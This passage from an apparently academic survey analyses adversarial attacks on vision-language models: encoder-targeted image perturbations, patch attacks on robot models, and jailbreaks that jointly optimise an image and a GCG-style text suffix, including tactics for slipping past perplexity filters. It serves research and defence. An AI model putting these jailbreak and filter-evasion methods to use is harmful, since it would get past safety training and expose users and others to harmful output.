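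*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents VT-Attack, an untargeted method that combines three losses to disrupt the visual tokens as thoroughly as possible. The feature loss pushes each token away from its clean value. The relation loss pushes each token away from the centre of its cluster, where the clusters are computed from the clean tokens and tend to follow the objects in the picture. The semantic loss makes the class token less similar to a caption of the image, so the attack also needs the text encoder that was trained alongside the image encoder.

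At a budget of 8/255, VT-Attack made the captions of eight open models much less similar to the images they described. It also worked across different questions. In a test on the model Otter, human judges counted an attack as successful if the answer didn't fit the image. An output-space attack succeeded on 81% of captions but only 14% of general questions, barely more than the 11% for tiny random noise. VT-Attack succeeded on 91% of captions and 72% of general questions. Combining its three losses added little, since the relation loss alone averaged 79% across three types of task and all three together averaged 82%.

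Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, reduced the method to a single loss, the untargeted cosine loss over patch tokens. They give two propositions to justify it. The first concerns a linear connector with weight matrix W:

‖change after the connector‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖change before the connector‖

Here σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, is the least factor by which W scales a vector's length. If it is above zero, any change to the features also changes the tokens. This guarantee is modest because σ_min may be tiny and a change in the tokens need not change the answer. It also doesn't strictly apply to the models in the experiments, because LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer MLP and OpenFlamingo uses cross-attention.

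The second proposition compares attacking the class token with attacking the n patch tokens. If both attacks make changes of equal size to the features they target, the class-token attack affects the language model's input at most about 3/√n as much as the patch-token attack. With 256 patches, that is 3/16, or about 19%. This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal size, which may not hold because the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, not features.

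The experiments support the choice more directly. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, with pixel changes limited to 2/255, attacking only the class token cut the CIDEr caption score from 115.5 to 43.6, while attacking only the patch tokens cut it to 10.8. Attacking both cut it to 22.0, so including the class token weakened the attack. The loss function mattered about as much, since replacing cosine similarity with Euclidean distance left the score at 46.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that a distance loss concentrates the change in a few dimensions, which the connector may largely ignore.

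VEAttack at 4/255 lowered caption scores on the COCO dataset by an average of 94.5% across three open models, but lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a question-answering set, by only 45.2%. Mei and colleagues found that the language model paid more attention to the words of the request when answering questions than when captioning, which would make its answers depend less on the image. Some of the gap must also come from the metrics, because a model that gets nothing useful from the image can still guess a yes/no answer, whereas a caption of the wrong scene scores close to zero.

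Attacking the whole model was still more effective when the attacker knew the task. One such attack cut LLaVA's caption score to 3.1, compared with 7.1 for VEAttack, and its accuracy on questions about text in images to 0%, compared with 10.1%. That attack took about 42 hours to process the caption set, while VEAttack took 8.5. The paper's main reported saving, a factor of eight, comes from a version of VEAttack with half as many steps and twice the pixel budget.

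An attack on one encoder doesn't always carry over to another. At 16/255, images built on ordinary CLIP reduced the caption score of MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, from 96.7 to 55.2. Images built on a version of CLIP hardened against attack reduced it to 8.9.

PA-Attack, a 2026 method by some of the same researchers, gives the tokens a direction to move in. It groups the token features of many ordinary images into clusters, represents each by a prototype vector p, and picks the prototype least similar to the image under attack. It then maximises

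Σ wᵢ [cos(zᵢ(x + δ), p) − cos(zᵢ(x + δ), zᵢ(x))]

The weights wᵢ are larger for patches that the encoder treats as important. PA-Attack counts as untargeted because the attacker doesn't choose the model's output, even though the attack moves the image's features toward a particular point.

### Why a target is harder to reach

Ruining an image's features is far easier than replacing them with those of another image. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports both kinds of attack on the same four models. The method minimises the mean squared error between encoder features to replace them, or maximises it to ruin them, using 50 optimisation steps and 1,000 randomly paired source and target images. A second language model judged whether the resulting one-sentence description matched the target or differed from the original.

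| Model | Untargeted success at ε = 0.05 | Targeted success at ε = 0.05 | Targeted success at ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision 3.2 2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM 7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The number of possible directions helps explain the gap. A feature vector with a thousand dimensions can move away from its clean value in a vast number of directions, and nearly all of them lead to something the language model cannot interpret correctly. A targeted attack, however, has to move the vector at every position in one particular direction.

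The budgets are large for an attack that the paper calls imperceptible. An ε of 0.05 is about 13/255, and 0.20 is 51/255. The low targeted success rates at these budgets more likely reflect a weak attack than robust models. Fifty steps may be too few, and squared error did badly in Mei and colleagues' comparison of losses. Phi-3.5-Vision's 2% targeted rate does not show general robustness, since the untargeted attack succeeded on it at least 93% of the time.

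The time and memory measurements are more persuasive. On Qwen2.5-VL, attacking through the encoder took about 100 seconds per image, while optimising through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Memory use on a single GPU fell from about 45% to 15%.

Some targeted methods try to change how a model identifies one object without affecting the rest of the scene. V-Attack (Nie and colleagues, 2026), for example, tries to make a model identify a dog as a cat by targeting value features, the vectors that carry content between patches inside the encoder's attention layers. A limited change like this would be harder to notice than a completely wrong description.

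### IPGA: attacking through a Q-Former

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, argue that earlier attacks neglected the connector. Their method, IPGA, uses a Q-Former as part of the surrogate. Developers train a Q-Former in two stages, first on pairs of images and captions and then together with a particular language model. Cao, Li and colleagues use the version from the end of the first stage, reasoning that it has learned to relate images to text but has not yet adapted to any one language model.

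The target is a sentence, such as "a blue passenger train on a track". IPGA turns the Q-Former's three training objectives into three losses on its 32 outputs.

- The contrastive loss finds the output most similar to the target sentence and increases that similarity. It adds a penalty if the image's original caption is still a better match.
- The generation loss uses the Q-Former's own text module to write a caption from the 32 outputs, and raises the probability of the target sentence.
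- The matching loss uses a classifier that judges whether an image and a sentence belong together. The attacker trains the image to match the target and to mismatch the original caption.

The generation loss resembles the cross-entropy loss of an output-space attack, and it contributed more than the other two losses in the paper's ablation. IPGA is still a representation-space attack, because the text module is part of the surrogate and the optimisation never uses the victim's answers. But its success is weaker evidence that attacks on features work without text than readers might expect from its name.

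For attacks on a whole scene, IPGA adds a fourth term that matches the encoder's summary of the image to the target sentence. The best setting weighted this term at 0.75 and the three Q-Former losses at 0.25 combined. Cao and colleagues then tested 1,000 images with pixel changes limited to 8/255, each with a randomly chosen target caption, and had GPT-4 judge whether the model's description fully matched the caption.

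| Model | Connector | IPGA | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 87.4% | 74.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 87.2% | 74.8% |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 75.1% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA 13B | Linear | 51.9% | 49.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | Linear | 40.4% | 34.2% |

The paper calls these tests black-box, but the surrogate contained the same pretrained encoder as each victim, so the access was grey-box. The rival attacks used the same encoder, so the comparison still isolates what the Q-Former adds. It adds 6 to 13 points when the victim also has a Q-Former. On LLaVA, which has no Q-Former, it adds 2.4 points, which is close to what chance could produce with 1,000 images.

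A second version, IPGA-R, protects the content that the attacker doesn't want to change. At each step it finds the three Q-Former outputs most similar to the target sentence and leaves them free to move. It then adds a penalty, the squared distance from the clean value, for each of the other 29. In one example, the attacker wants the model to call a brown house red while still describing a boy's snowsuit correctly. (The encoder term has to go, since it acts on the whole image. The paper's method section removes it with a weight of α = 1, but its settings list α = 0, which in the stated formula would remove the Q-Former losses instead.)

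To test this, Cao and colleagues paired each image with a target question and an unrelated one, and kept the 1,065 cases in which every model answered both correctly before the attack. On BLIP-2, IPGA-R produced the attacker's answer 83.3% of the time and left 85.2% of the unrelated answers correct. The strongest earlier attack succeeded almost as often, at 81.7%, but left only 60.9% of the unrelated answers correct. On LLaVA, IPGA-R succeeded 65.5% of the time and left 76.7% of the unrelated answers correct, compared with 61.2% and 64.6% for the strongest earlier attack. The extra module therefore mainly makes the attack harder to notice, though roughly one unrelated answer in seven still went wrong on BLIP-2 and one in four on MiniGPT-4.

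The attacks succeed much less often on commercial models. On 500 images, IPGA-R obtained the chosen answer 16.6% of the time on GPT-4 and 8.2% on Gemini 2.5. Plain IPGA reached 15.0% and 10.6%, and the best earlier attack reached 10.4% and 6.2%. Both models answered over 91% of the unrelated questions correctly under either version of IPGA.

These rates probably overstate somewhat how well the attacker can control the model's answer. The experiment did not test random noise of the same size for comparison, and if a question has only two plausible answers, any disturbance that makes the model wrong also produces the answer the attacker chose. But IPGA beat several other attacks whose rates would have been raised by the same effect. The evidence supports some transfer to closed models of that generation, at a rate high enough for an attacker who can try many images and needs only a few to work.

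### TokRA: replacing every visual token

TokRA, the method behind the example of the tabby cat on the dog's stone steps, applies the targeted cosine loss to every image token. Zhang and colleagues resize the target image to the source's dimensions so that both produce the same number of tokens, then align each source token with its counterpart in the target. On Qwen3-VL, the loss averages over all four routes from the image to the language model, so it covers everything the language model receives from the image.

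This design avoids a weakness of output-space attacks, in which optimising for the word "cat" raises the evidence for a cat but doesn't require removing the evidence for a dog. Moving a token towards its value in the cat photograph also moves it away from whatever made it look like part of a dog.

Zhang and colleagues tested both effects separately. The 469 image pairs came from 102 categories and ranged from closely related objects to unrelated ones. After 500 optimisation steps, they asked the model independent questions about each image. Their strict criterion, complete replacement, required the model to name the target, confirm it, deny the source and answer coherently.

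| Budget | TokRA, complete replacement | TokRA, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% |

Complete replacement reached 72% at a budget of 16/255. An output-space attack reached about 24% at 4/255 and stayed there as the budget grew. TokRA did better on every question except naming the main object, which the output-space attacker had optimised for.

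The comparison favours TokRA in two ways. The output-space attack used one question, without the universal training that other researchers had already shown to help with unseen questions. It also stopped as soon as the target word became the model's most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues stopped early because further optimisation damaged the model's language, but this left a larger budget largely unused, which may explain the plateau. The result shows that TokRA beats a simple output-space attack at replacing content, but a well-trained universal attack might come closer.

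A targeted version of PA-Attack, which Zhang and colleagues built for comparison, never achieved complete replacement on images. At 16/255 it made the model deny the source in 31% of pairs but name the target in fewer than 1%. In the main text, they attribute this to a global objective that ignores position, but their appendix gives a loss that matches tokens position by position, as TokRA does. The adapted attack also used a fixed step of 4/255, which equaled or exceeded the entire budget in three of the five settings, and aligned only the encoder's final layer. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against PA-Attack, which its designers never meant to be targeted. The results are still useful as a baseline. Even at 1/255 the model wrongly confirmed the target in 8% of pairs, so some of TokRA's confirmations are presumably also model errors that the attack didn't cause.

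TokRA needed smaller pixel changes on video than on still images. Across 128 pairs of five-second clips, it achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of cases at 1/255, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3%. At 2/255, complete replacement rose to 63%, against 6% for the output-space attack. TokRA's success varied by less than eight points as the number of sampled frames rose from 4 to 20, so the number of frames doesn't explain the difference from still images. The videos also came from a different dataset, with fewer and possibly easier categories. TokRA changes only the frames that the model samples, so the attacker has to know the sampling rate. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the changes survive video compression.

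An attack that partly fails can still mislead. At 4/255, the model confirmed the target but failed at least one of the other tests for 42% of the image pairs. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model often merges the two images into a single plausible scene, which they call semantic fusion. In one case, they altered a film scene to resemble a clip of someone peeling a potato. The model described a person peeling something with a knife, but placed the action outdoors with the woman from the film and identified the main object as a banana. Nothing in the description itself would suggest tampering to a human reader.

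The evidence for TokRA is narrow. All its successes are on the Qwen family, with a complete-replacement rate of 33.0% on Qwen2.5-VL at 4/255. On LLaVA-1.5 the optimisation did not converge within 500 steps, and the paper reports no success rate. VEAttack severely degraded LLaVA-1.5's performance at 2/255, so the difficulty seems to be steering the features to a chosen target rather than changing them. The tests do not cover transfer to other models. A single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored every answer, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

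TokRA's 33% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B is also evidence that the squared-error attack's targeted rates are low because the attack is weak. The squared-error attack reached only 9% on the 3B version at 13/255 under a looser criterion, although the models and image pairs differ.

### Is the connector a weak point of its own?

All the attacks above reach the language model through the connector, but this doesn't mean the connector causes the weakness. If it did, targeting the features after the connector should work better than targeting those before it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the 469 pairs at 4/255, changing only which features the loss measured.

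| Features in the loss | Complete replacement |
|---|---|
| After the connector, main stream only | 12.6% |
| After the connector, all four streams (TokRA) | 38.2% |
| Before the connector, all four streams | 47.1% |
| After the connector, three DeepStack streams only | 50.1% |

Aiming the attack before the connector worked nine points better than aiming it after. With 469 pairs, the standard error on each rate is about 2.3 points, so this gap is probably real, whereas the three-point gap between the last two rows could be chance. The best version also does not use the main stream, so TokRA's headline setting ranks only third of four.

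The last row seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that recolouring an object in the DeepStack streams alone changed none of Qwen3-VL 8B's answers. But they replaced some streams and held the others fixed, whereas in TokRA the attacker changes pixels, which changes every stream because they all come from the same encoder. The DeepStack streams leave the encoder after layers 8, 16 and 24 of 27, so making layer 24 resemble the target largely changes layer 27 too, which feeds the main stream. The intermediate layers may just be easier to optimise, and the ablation doesn't show that the language model's answer comes from them.

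Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite choice in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*. They attack vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by fine-tuning a VLM to output robot movements. The attacker cannot access the VLA but knows which public VLM it came from, and uses that VLM to optimise a patch. The patch covers 5% of the camera image, can contain any pixels, and must work at any position.

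The main loss acts on the tokens after the connector because those are what the language model receives. One term makes each token less similar to its own clean value than to the clean values at other positions, which scrambles the layout. Another directly lowers each token's similarity to its own clean value. Both terms apply to the whole grid, so the patch has to affect tokens for parts of the image it doesn't cover.

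In simulation, the robot model OpenVLA completed 68.8% of its tasks without a patch, 49.0% with a patch of random noise and 35.5% with the optimised patch. Adding a loss that suppresses words from the instruction, such as the name of the object to pick up, in the language model's middle layers reduced this to 33.2%. UniVLA completed 93.1% without a patch, 67.6% with random noise, 48.1% with the optimised patch and 46.0% with the added loss. Pang and colleagues also adapted two earlier attacks to the same access, and these left OpenVLA at 46.2% and 41.5%.

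This is good evidence that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses, but a poor test of the connector. The earlier attacks differ from the patch in their losses as well as in where they act, and the published comparison doesn't include a patch with the same loss aimed at a different part of the model. In a further experiment, patches optimised on LLaVA-1.5, which has the same language model as OpenVLA but a different encoder, left OpenVLA completing 43.8% of tasks. Sharing the visual side therefore matters more than sharing the language model, but the encoder and connector changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

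The attack had little effect on π0.5, a robot model whose developers had updated much of the original VLM. The model's success rate was 93.6% with the patch and 94.6% with random noise. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the retraining and to the model's method of producing movements, which refines a noisy trajectory over many steps and may smooth out disturbances. They didn't test the two explanations separately or run trials on physical robots.

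The design of the connector may reconcile these results. Qwen3-VL's connector takes in 4,608 numbers per position and puts out 4,096. It can discard little, so features that match before the connector will nearly match after it, and the attacker gains nothing by targeting the connector's output instead of the encoder's. A Q-Former condenses several hundred feature vectors into 32. An attack on the encoder's output may therefore change details that the Q-Former discards, which fits IPGA's larger gains on Q-Former models. For the simple connectors that most current open models use, no experiment yet shows a weakness beyond the one they inherit from the encoder.

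### When the model discards tokens

Many systems prune or merge visual tokens to save computation, often by scoring each token and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Recent attacks, such as CAGE and a feature-aware token attack from September 2026, target models that do this.

The losses above count every token equally, including those a compressed model discards. Suppose a model keeps 64 of 576 tokens. An attack that corrupts only the other 512 would have a nearly perfect average loss but no direct effect on the answer. Testing with such an attack could make a compressed model seem robust when it isn't. An attacker who knows about the compression can concentrate on the tokens most likely to be kept. The scores used to choose those tokens also depend on the pixels, so an attacker might be able to make the model discard the tokens that show the object it is being asked about.

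Heavy compression doesn't provide much protection by itself, at least against untargeted attacks. BLIP-2 passes only 32 tokens to its language model. VT-Attack, which targets the encoder and isn't designed around the compression, lowered the similarity between BLIP-2's captions and the images from 30.4 to 20.3. For LLaVA, which passes on every patch, the similarity fell from 31.9 to 20.3.

### Who could write visual tokens directly?

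Every attack in this section works by changing pixels. An attacker who could write the visual tokens directly would have a much easier task, with no pixel budget to respect and no encoder to optimise through. They could reproduce any pixel attack by running the encoder on an altered image and copying the result, and they could also supply vectors that no image would produce. These might include the language model's vectors for ordinary words, which would place a written instruction in the slot reserved for the picture.

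Two system designs could allow this in principle. In split inference, a phone or camera runs the encoder and sends the visual tokens to a server that runs the language model. A user with a modified client could send any vectors, and an image filter would have no image to inspect. In cached inference, a service stores an image's tokens to avoid encoding it again for each question. Someone who altered the stored tokens could change the answers given to every later user who asks about that image.

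There is very little evidence that attackers alter features directly, either during split inference or in a cache. Zhou, Wu and Jiang's reconstruction of access codes shows that intermediate tokens are worth protecting from being read, but it doesn't involve altering them. None of the experiments above measures how much more an attacker gains from direct access to features than from changing pixels. That would be worth testing for split inference, because the attacker needs only an account and a modified program. The cached case is less interesting, because an attacker who can write to a service's cache can probably also replace the image or edit the text of the request.

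## Experiments on open models: optimising an image and a text suffix together

A user trying to jailbreak a model can tune an image and a text suffix together. The usual way to find a suffix is GCG, the text attack that Bailey and colleagues compared with their images. Zou and colleagues published it in 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Later researchers combined it with pixel attacks or replaced it with a way of changing the text that needs less computation.

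### How to optimise a string of tokens

GCG uses the same cross-entropy loss as an output-space attack on pixels. The target is usually the opening of a reply that agrees to the request. The attacker can't change a token slightly, but can still compute a gradient for it because the model represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient has a number for every entry, including those for tokens that aren't in the suffix. If the number is 0.2 for the current token and −0.5 for another, replacing the current token with the other should lower the loss by about 0.7.

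This is only an estimate, because the gradient describes a tiny change and a swap is a large one. The real change might be −0.1 or +0.3. GCG therefore tests its guesses:

1. At each position in the suffix, list the tokens that the gradient rates most promising.
2. Build a batch of candidate suffixes, each with one random position changed to a token from its list.
3. Run the model on every candidate and measure the actual loss.
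4. Keep the best candidate and repeat.

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 640,000 single-token swaps. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran GCG with a list of 256 replacement tokens for each position, which leaves 5,120 swaps, and tested 512 candidates at each step. Over 500 steps, that makes 256,000 trials. If the suffix is meant to work on many requests, each trial must be run on several of them.

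### One loss, two kinds of variable

The joint attack minimises one loss over both inputs:

minimise (1/n) Σ −log p(tᵢ | x + δ, qᵢ ‖ s) over δ and s, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and s having m tokens

Here qᵢ is one of n harmful requests, tᵢ is the reply the attacker wants, s is the suffix, and ‖ joins two strings. As in universal training for images, the result is one image and one suffix for all the requests. Jain and colleagues write the general problem with a separate budget for each input. In this case the image budget is measured in intensity levels and the suffix budget in tokens. There is no known way to say how many tokens are equivalent to 8/255, so a study that sets one budget high can make that half of the attack look stronger.

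A single backward pass gives the gradients for both the image and the suffix, but the attacker can update the image faster. One step changes every pixel value, while changing one suffix token takes hundreds of trials.

Wang, Hu and colleagues hold the suffix fixed for 50 image steps, then hold the image fixed for 20 suffix steps, and repeat this cycle 50 times. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, optimise both in one loop, making ten image updates for each suffix update. Their 2,000 iterations allow about 200 token swaps, or ten per position. As printed, one update in each paper would make the target reply less likely, presumably because of a sign error in the text and not in the experiments. The two papers used different models and judges, so their results don't show which schedule is better.

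### The Universal Master Key

Wang, Ji and colleagues designed their attack, the Universal Master Key (UMK), to overcome two failures of image attacks. The image that Qi and colleagues trained on 66 derogatory sentences made MiniGPT-4 produce toxic text that often ignored the request. An image trained to make the model agree to requests could get agreement without harmful content. In one case, the model agreed to write a message encouraging self-harm, then wrote one offering support.

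UMK combines the two objectives. It first optimises an image, starting from random noise, for 5,000 steps on the derogatory sentences, with no text input. It then adds a 20-token suffix and optimises the image and suffix together to make the model agree to requests, using 66 requests from AdvBench. UMK does not limit how much the image can change.

Human judges rated MiniGPT-4's answers to 100 other AdvBench requests, counting an answer as a success only if it was relevant, useful and harmful. The success rate was 37% without an attack, 50% with a GCG suffix, 64% with Qi and colleagues' image, 83% with an image trained for agreement, and 96% with UMK.

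The gap between 50% and 96% doesn't measure the image's effect alone, because UMK also has the extra training stage. In the ablations, the image reached 89% with both training stages but no suffix, so the suffix added 7 points. With only the agreement stage, adding the suffix raised the rate from 83% to 92%. Each gain is a little under two standard errors for samples of this size, so the suffix probably helps, but its effect could be small.

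The suffix might help only because it gives the attacker more tokens to control. To test this, Wang, Ji and colleagues replaced it with a second optimised image, which occupies 32 tokens. On Qi and colleagues' 40 instructions, the two images did worse than the image and suffix in every category, for example 68.9% against 95.6% on disinformation. With two images, the model tended to agree twice, or to agree and then stop. This suggests that text contributes something a second image doesn't, but the model may also have handled two images badly, since VLMs of this kind mostly train on one image at a time.

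UMK scored lower than Qi and colleagues' image in one category, threats to humanity as a whole (46.7% against 60.0%). All the percentages in that category are multiples of one fifteenth, so the difference may be only two answers out of 15.

### Replacing the token search

Searching for tokens is slow and produces strings that look like gibberish. *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by rewriting the request in ordinary language instead of adding a suffix. The method, BAP, first perturbs an image at 32/255 so that the model tends to produce encouraging sentences whatever the request. With the image fixed, ChatGPT then rewrites the request up to five times, using the model's last answer to decide what to change. BAP therefore optimises the image and the text separately, with no shared gradient.

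BAP succeeded on 68.2% of requests on MiniGPT-4, 79.5% on LLaVA and 67.5% on InstructBLIP, averaged over 13 categories. Without an attack, the rates were between 37% and 43%, mainly because all three models answered at least 80% of requests in five categories, including financial advice and political lobbying. The effect is clearer on requests about illegal activity, where BAP raised MiniGPT-4's rate from 2.1% to 59.0%. In the fairest comparison with other attacks, where the rivals used images made for the category under test, BAP's average lead was 11 points over one and 18 over the other, smaller than the paper's headline gain of 29 points.

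Much of BAP's success depends on the rewriting, since removing it lowered success by up to 49.5 points. The rewriting also gives BAP several attempts at each request, with a language model as the judge of when to stop. If that judge wrongly passed 5% of failures, five attempts would produce a false success on 23% of the requests that the target model always refused. Three volunteers checked the answers, which should limit these false successes.

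Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025), in *Defense-to-Attack*, keep the encouraging image and the rewriting, and add a suffix that a small language model writes. GPT-4o rewrites the request in the style of a safety notice. A fine-tuned GPT-2 then appends ten tokens. During training, the target model answers the full prompt and GPT-4o scores the answer R = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. GPT-2 learns to maximise

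E[R] − β · KL(fine-tuned GPT-2 ‖ original GPT-2)

The KL term measures how far the fine-tuned model's word choices have moved from the original's. Penalising this shift stops GPT-2 from producing the same few strings repeatedly. Most of the computation happens during training, and the attacker then needs only one suffix and one attempt per request.

On MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests paired with images, this method (Defense2Attack) succeeded 77–82% of the time on three open models, 18 to 21 points above BAP. But GPT-2 had trained on prompts from all 13 topics in that benchmark. On RedTeam-2K, which GPT-2 had not seen, the method led BAP by at most 2.4 points on the same three models. Matching BAP with one attempt instead of five is still more efficient. However, GPT-4o both supplied the reward and judged the final results, so GPT-2 may partly have learned what GPT-4o scores as harmful.

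*JailBound*, by Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), changes the objective as well as the search. It starts from the idea that a model's internal features distinguish safe from unsafe requests even when its answer doesn't. At each layer where image and text information mix, the attacker trains a linear classifier that estimates the probability that an input is unsafe, σ(w · h + b), where h is the layer's feature vector and σ is the sigmoid function. The attack then moves h to a point that the classifier considers safe:

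h(target) = h − d · w/‖w‖

The distance d is how far h must travel for the estimated probability to fall to 0.3. Suppose w · h + b = 3, which means a 95% probability of being unsafe, and ‖w‖ = 2. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to a score of −0.85, so d = 3.85/2, or about 1.9. (The method uses the average distance over many examples.)

JailBound minimises the distance to this target by optimising an image perturbation of at most 8/255 and a 20-token suffix together. It also penalises movement in the wrong direction, large pixel changes and unnatural suffixes. The printed direction formula rewards movement towards the unsafe side, away from the target, so it probably contains another sign error. To update the suffix, JailBound computes where the gradient would move each token's vector and picks the nearest real token. This needs no trials, so 100 to 150 iterations are enough, but after a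 small move the nearest token will often be the one already there.

DGSIP, a 2026 method introduced by Pi, Yang and colleagues in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models via Dissonance-Guided Suffix Optimization and Image–Phrase Injection*, is designed to guide the suffix with a better signal than the gradient. It compares the target's predictions with those of a model that has had no safety training. If a token is likely under that model but not under the target, safety training has probably suppressed it, and DGSIP uses such tokens to guide the suffix. For the image, it optimises the wording and appearance of a visible phrase, so it combines a text suffix with an instruction in the image and uses no pixel noise. Pi and colleagues report that it beat earlier attacks on several open models.

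### How much each half adds

Three studies tested the suffix and the image both separately and together. The UMK row below uses the version with only the agreement stage, so that every column has the same objective.

| Study and model | No attack | Suffix alone | Image alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMK, MiniGPT-4 | 37% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues, LLaVA 7B | – | 75% | 46% | 80% |
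| Wang, Hu and colleagues, MiniGPT-v2 | – | 77% | 66% | 85% |
| JailBound, Llama 3.2 11B | 73.1% | 80.4% | 82.0% | 94.4% |
| JailBound, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30.7% | 66.2% | 54.8% | 91.4% |
| JailBound, MiniGPT-4 | 57.7% | 82.1% | 74.0% | 97.2% |

The joint attack beat the better single attack in every row, by 5 to 25 points. It is much less clear whether the image or the suffix contributes more. On MiniGPT-4, the image is far stronger than the suffix in the UMK study but weaker in JailBound. The different attack budgets probably explain much of this disagreement. Both suffixes had 20 tokens, but UMK allowed unlimited changes to the image over thousands of steps, while JailBound limited the changes to 8/255 and ran at most 150 iterations.

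Whether the image or the suffix is stronger can also depend on how many requests the attack must work on. In Wang, Hu and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA, the suffix was stronger when one attack had to work on many requests (75% to 46%), but the image was stronger when they optimised for a single request (70% to 50%).

The comparison doesn't give each attack the same amount of computation. The joint attack took 2,500 image steps, against 5,000 for the image-only attack, but each step also averaged gradients from five nearby images to help the result generalise, so it needed about 15,000 gradient calculations against 5,000. It ran about 128,000 text trials, half as many as GCG, for a suffix half as long. The joint attack did well with fewer text trials, but some of its advantage may come from the gradient averaging, which the single attacks didn't use.

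Of the three ablations, only JailBound's separates the effect of using both inputs from the effect of optimising them together. When Song and colleagues optimised the image and the suffix independently and then combined them, the success rate was 88.3% on Llama, 80.4% on Qwen and 91.4% on MiniGPT-4. Joint optimisation added another 6 percentage points on Llama and MiniGPT-4 and 11 on Qwen, so at least half of its gain over the better single-input attack came from using both inputs.

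A simpler alternative is to try the suffix first, then the image if the suffix fails. If the two failed independently, this would succeed 84.7% of the time on Qwen, 95.3% on MiniGPT-4 and 96.5% on Llama. But both would tend to fail on the same difficult requests, so the true figures would be lower. The joint attack is clearly better than these estimates only on Qwen.

Qwen also refused most often without an attack. It complied with 2.9% of requests about illegal activity when there was no attack, 30.9% with the suffix alone, 22.1% with the image alone, 64.7% with both optimised separately, and 82.4% with both optimised together. Joint attacks may matter most when neither the image nor the suffix is enough alone.

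### What the judges count

JailBound has the weakest criterion for success of the three studies. It counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list meant to detect refusals. Nonsense can therefore count as a success. The list also includes "however", "note" and "public", so a harmful answer with a caveat that uses one of these words counts as a failure. This criterion may be why Llama 3.2 appears to comply with 73% of the requests without any attack.

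Song and colleagues' ablation shows that the success rate, the main metric, can rise while the answers become less useful to the attacker. When they removed the penalty on large changes and unnatural suffixes, the success rate rose from 91.4% to 95.2%, but the relevance of the answers fell from 4.67 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 5.

Wang, Hu and colleagues scored the same LLaVA answers in two ways, and the joint attack showed an advantage in only one of them. On single requests, a search for refusal phrases put the success rate at 99% for the suffix, the image and the joint attack. When GPT-4 judged whether the answers fulfilled the request, the rates were 50%, 70% and 80%. On the many-request test, the suffix alone had a higher success rate than the joint attack in the phrase search (92% against 88%) but a lower one when GPT-4 judged the answers (75% against 80%).

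GPT-4 and similar judges are better at recognising empty answers, but they can disagree with one another. Ying and colleagues found that LLaVA complied with 42.8% of unmodified requests, and Zhao and colleagues found 20.7% on an overlapping set. Comparing success rates across papers is risky when the results differ this much before any attack.

### Who can control both inputs

Wang, Ji and colleagues assume a malicious user who has full access to the model's weights and a single exchange with a chatbot. This user doesn't need to hide changes to the image from anyone, so it makes sense not to limit them. JailBound's limit of 8/255 would help the attacker only if someone inspected the uploads.

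But an attacker who runs the model privately has easier options. They could retrain it to stop refusing, or write the first words of its answer themselves. In Rahmatullaev and colleagues' test on Phi-3.5, writing the first words worked about twice as often as their original universal image. A joint attack is more useful against someone else's service that runs a known open model, where the attacker can submit text and images but can't change the weights or write the start of the answer.

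A third party who plants an image doesn't control the text suffix. UMK offers some evidence about what the image can do alone. Wang, Ji and colleagues gave MiniGPT-4 the image without the suffix, along with 1,225 prompts that invite toxic continuations. By one automated measure, 77.0% of the outputs were toxic, compared with 72.0% for the image trained only for agreement and 67.2% for Qi and colleagues' image. Training with a suffix evidently didn't make the image dependent on it, at least for toxic language. The test doesn't show whether the image alone would make the model carry out a third party's instructions.

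An attacker who writes a web page or an email that an assistant will read can supply both text and an image, but their text sits inside a document, and they don't know what the user will ask. In these studies, the suffix directly follows a harmful request that the attacker wrote, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work from a web page or an email.

### Odd strings and older models

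An optimised suffix may also be easy to detect. Filters can measure its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that optimising an image as well allows a shorter suffix, which lowers the perplexity. This would help against a filter that scores the whole prompt. Suppose a request has 15 ordinary tokens with an average negative log-probability of 3, and each suffix token has 10. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 1,100 with 20 suffix tokens and 330 with ten. A filter that scores short stretches of text separately would give the suffix the same high perplexity in both cases. Rewritten requests, as in BAP, should be harder to detect this way because they read as ordinary language.

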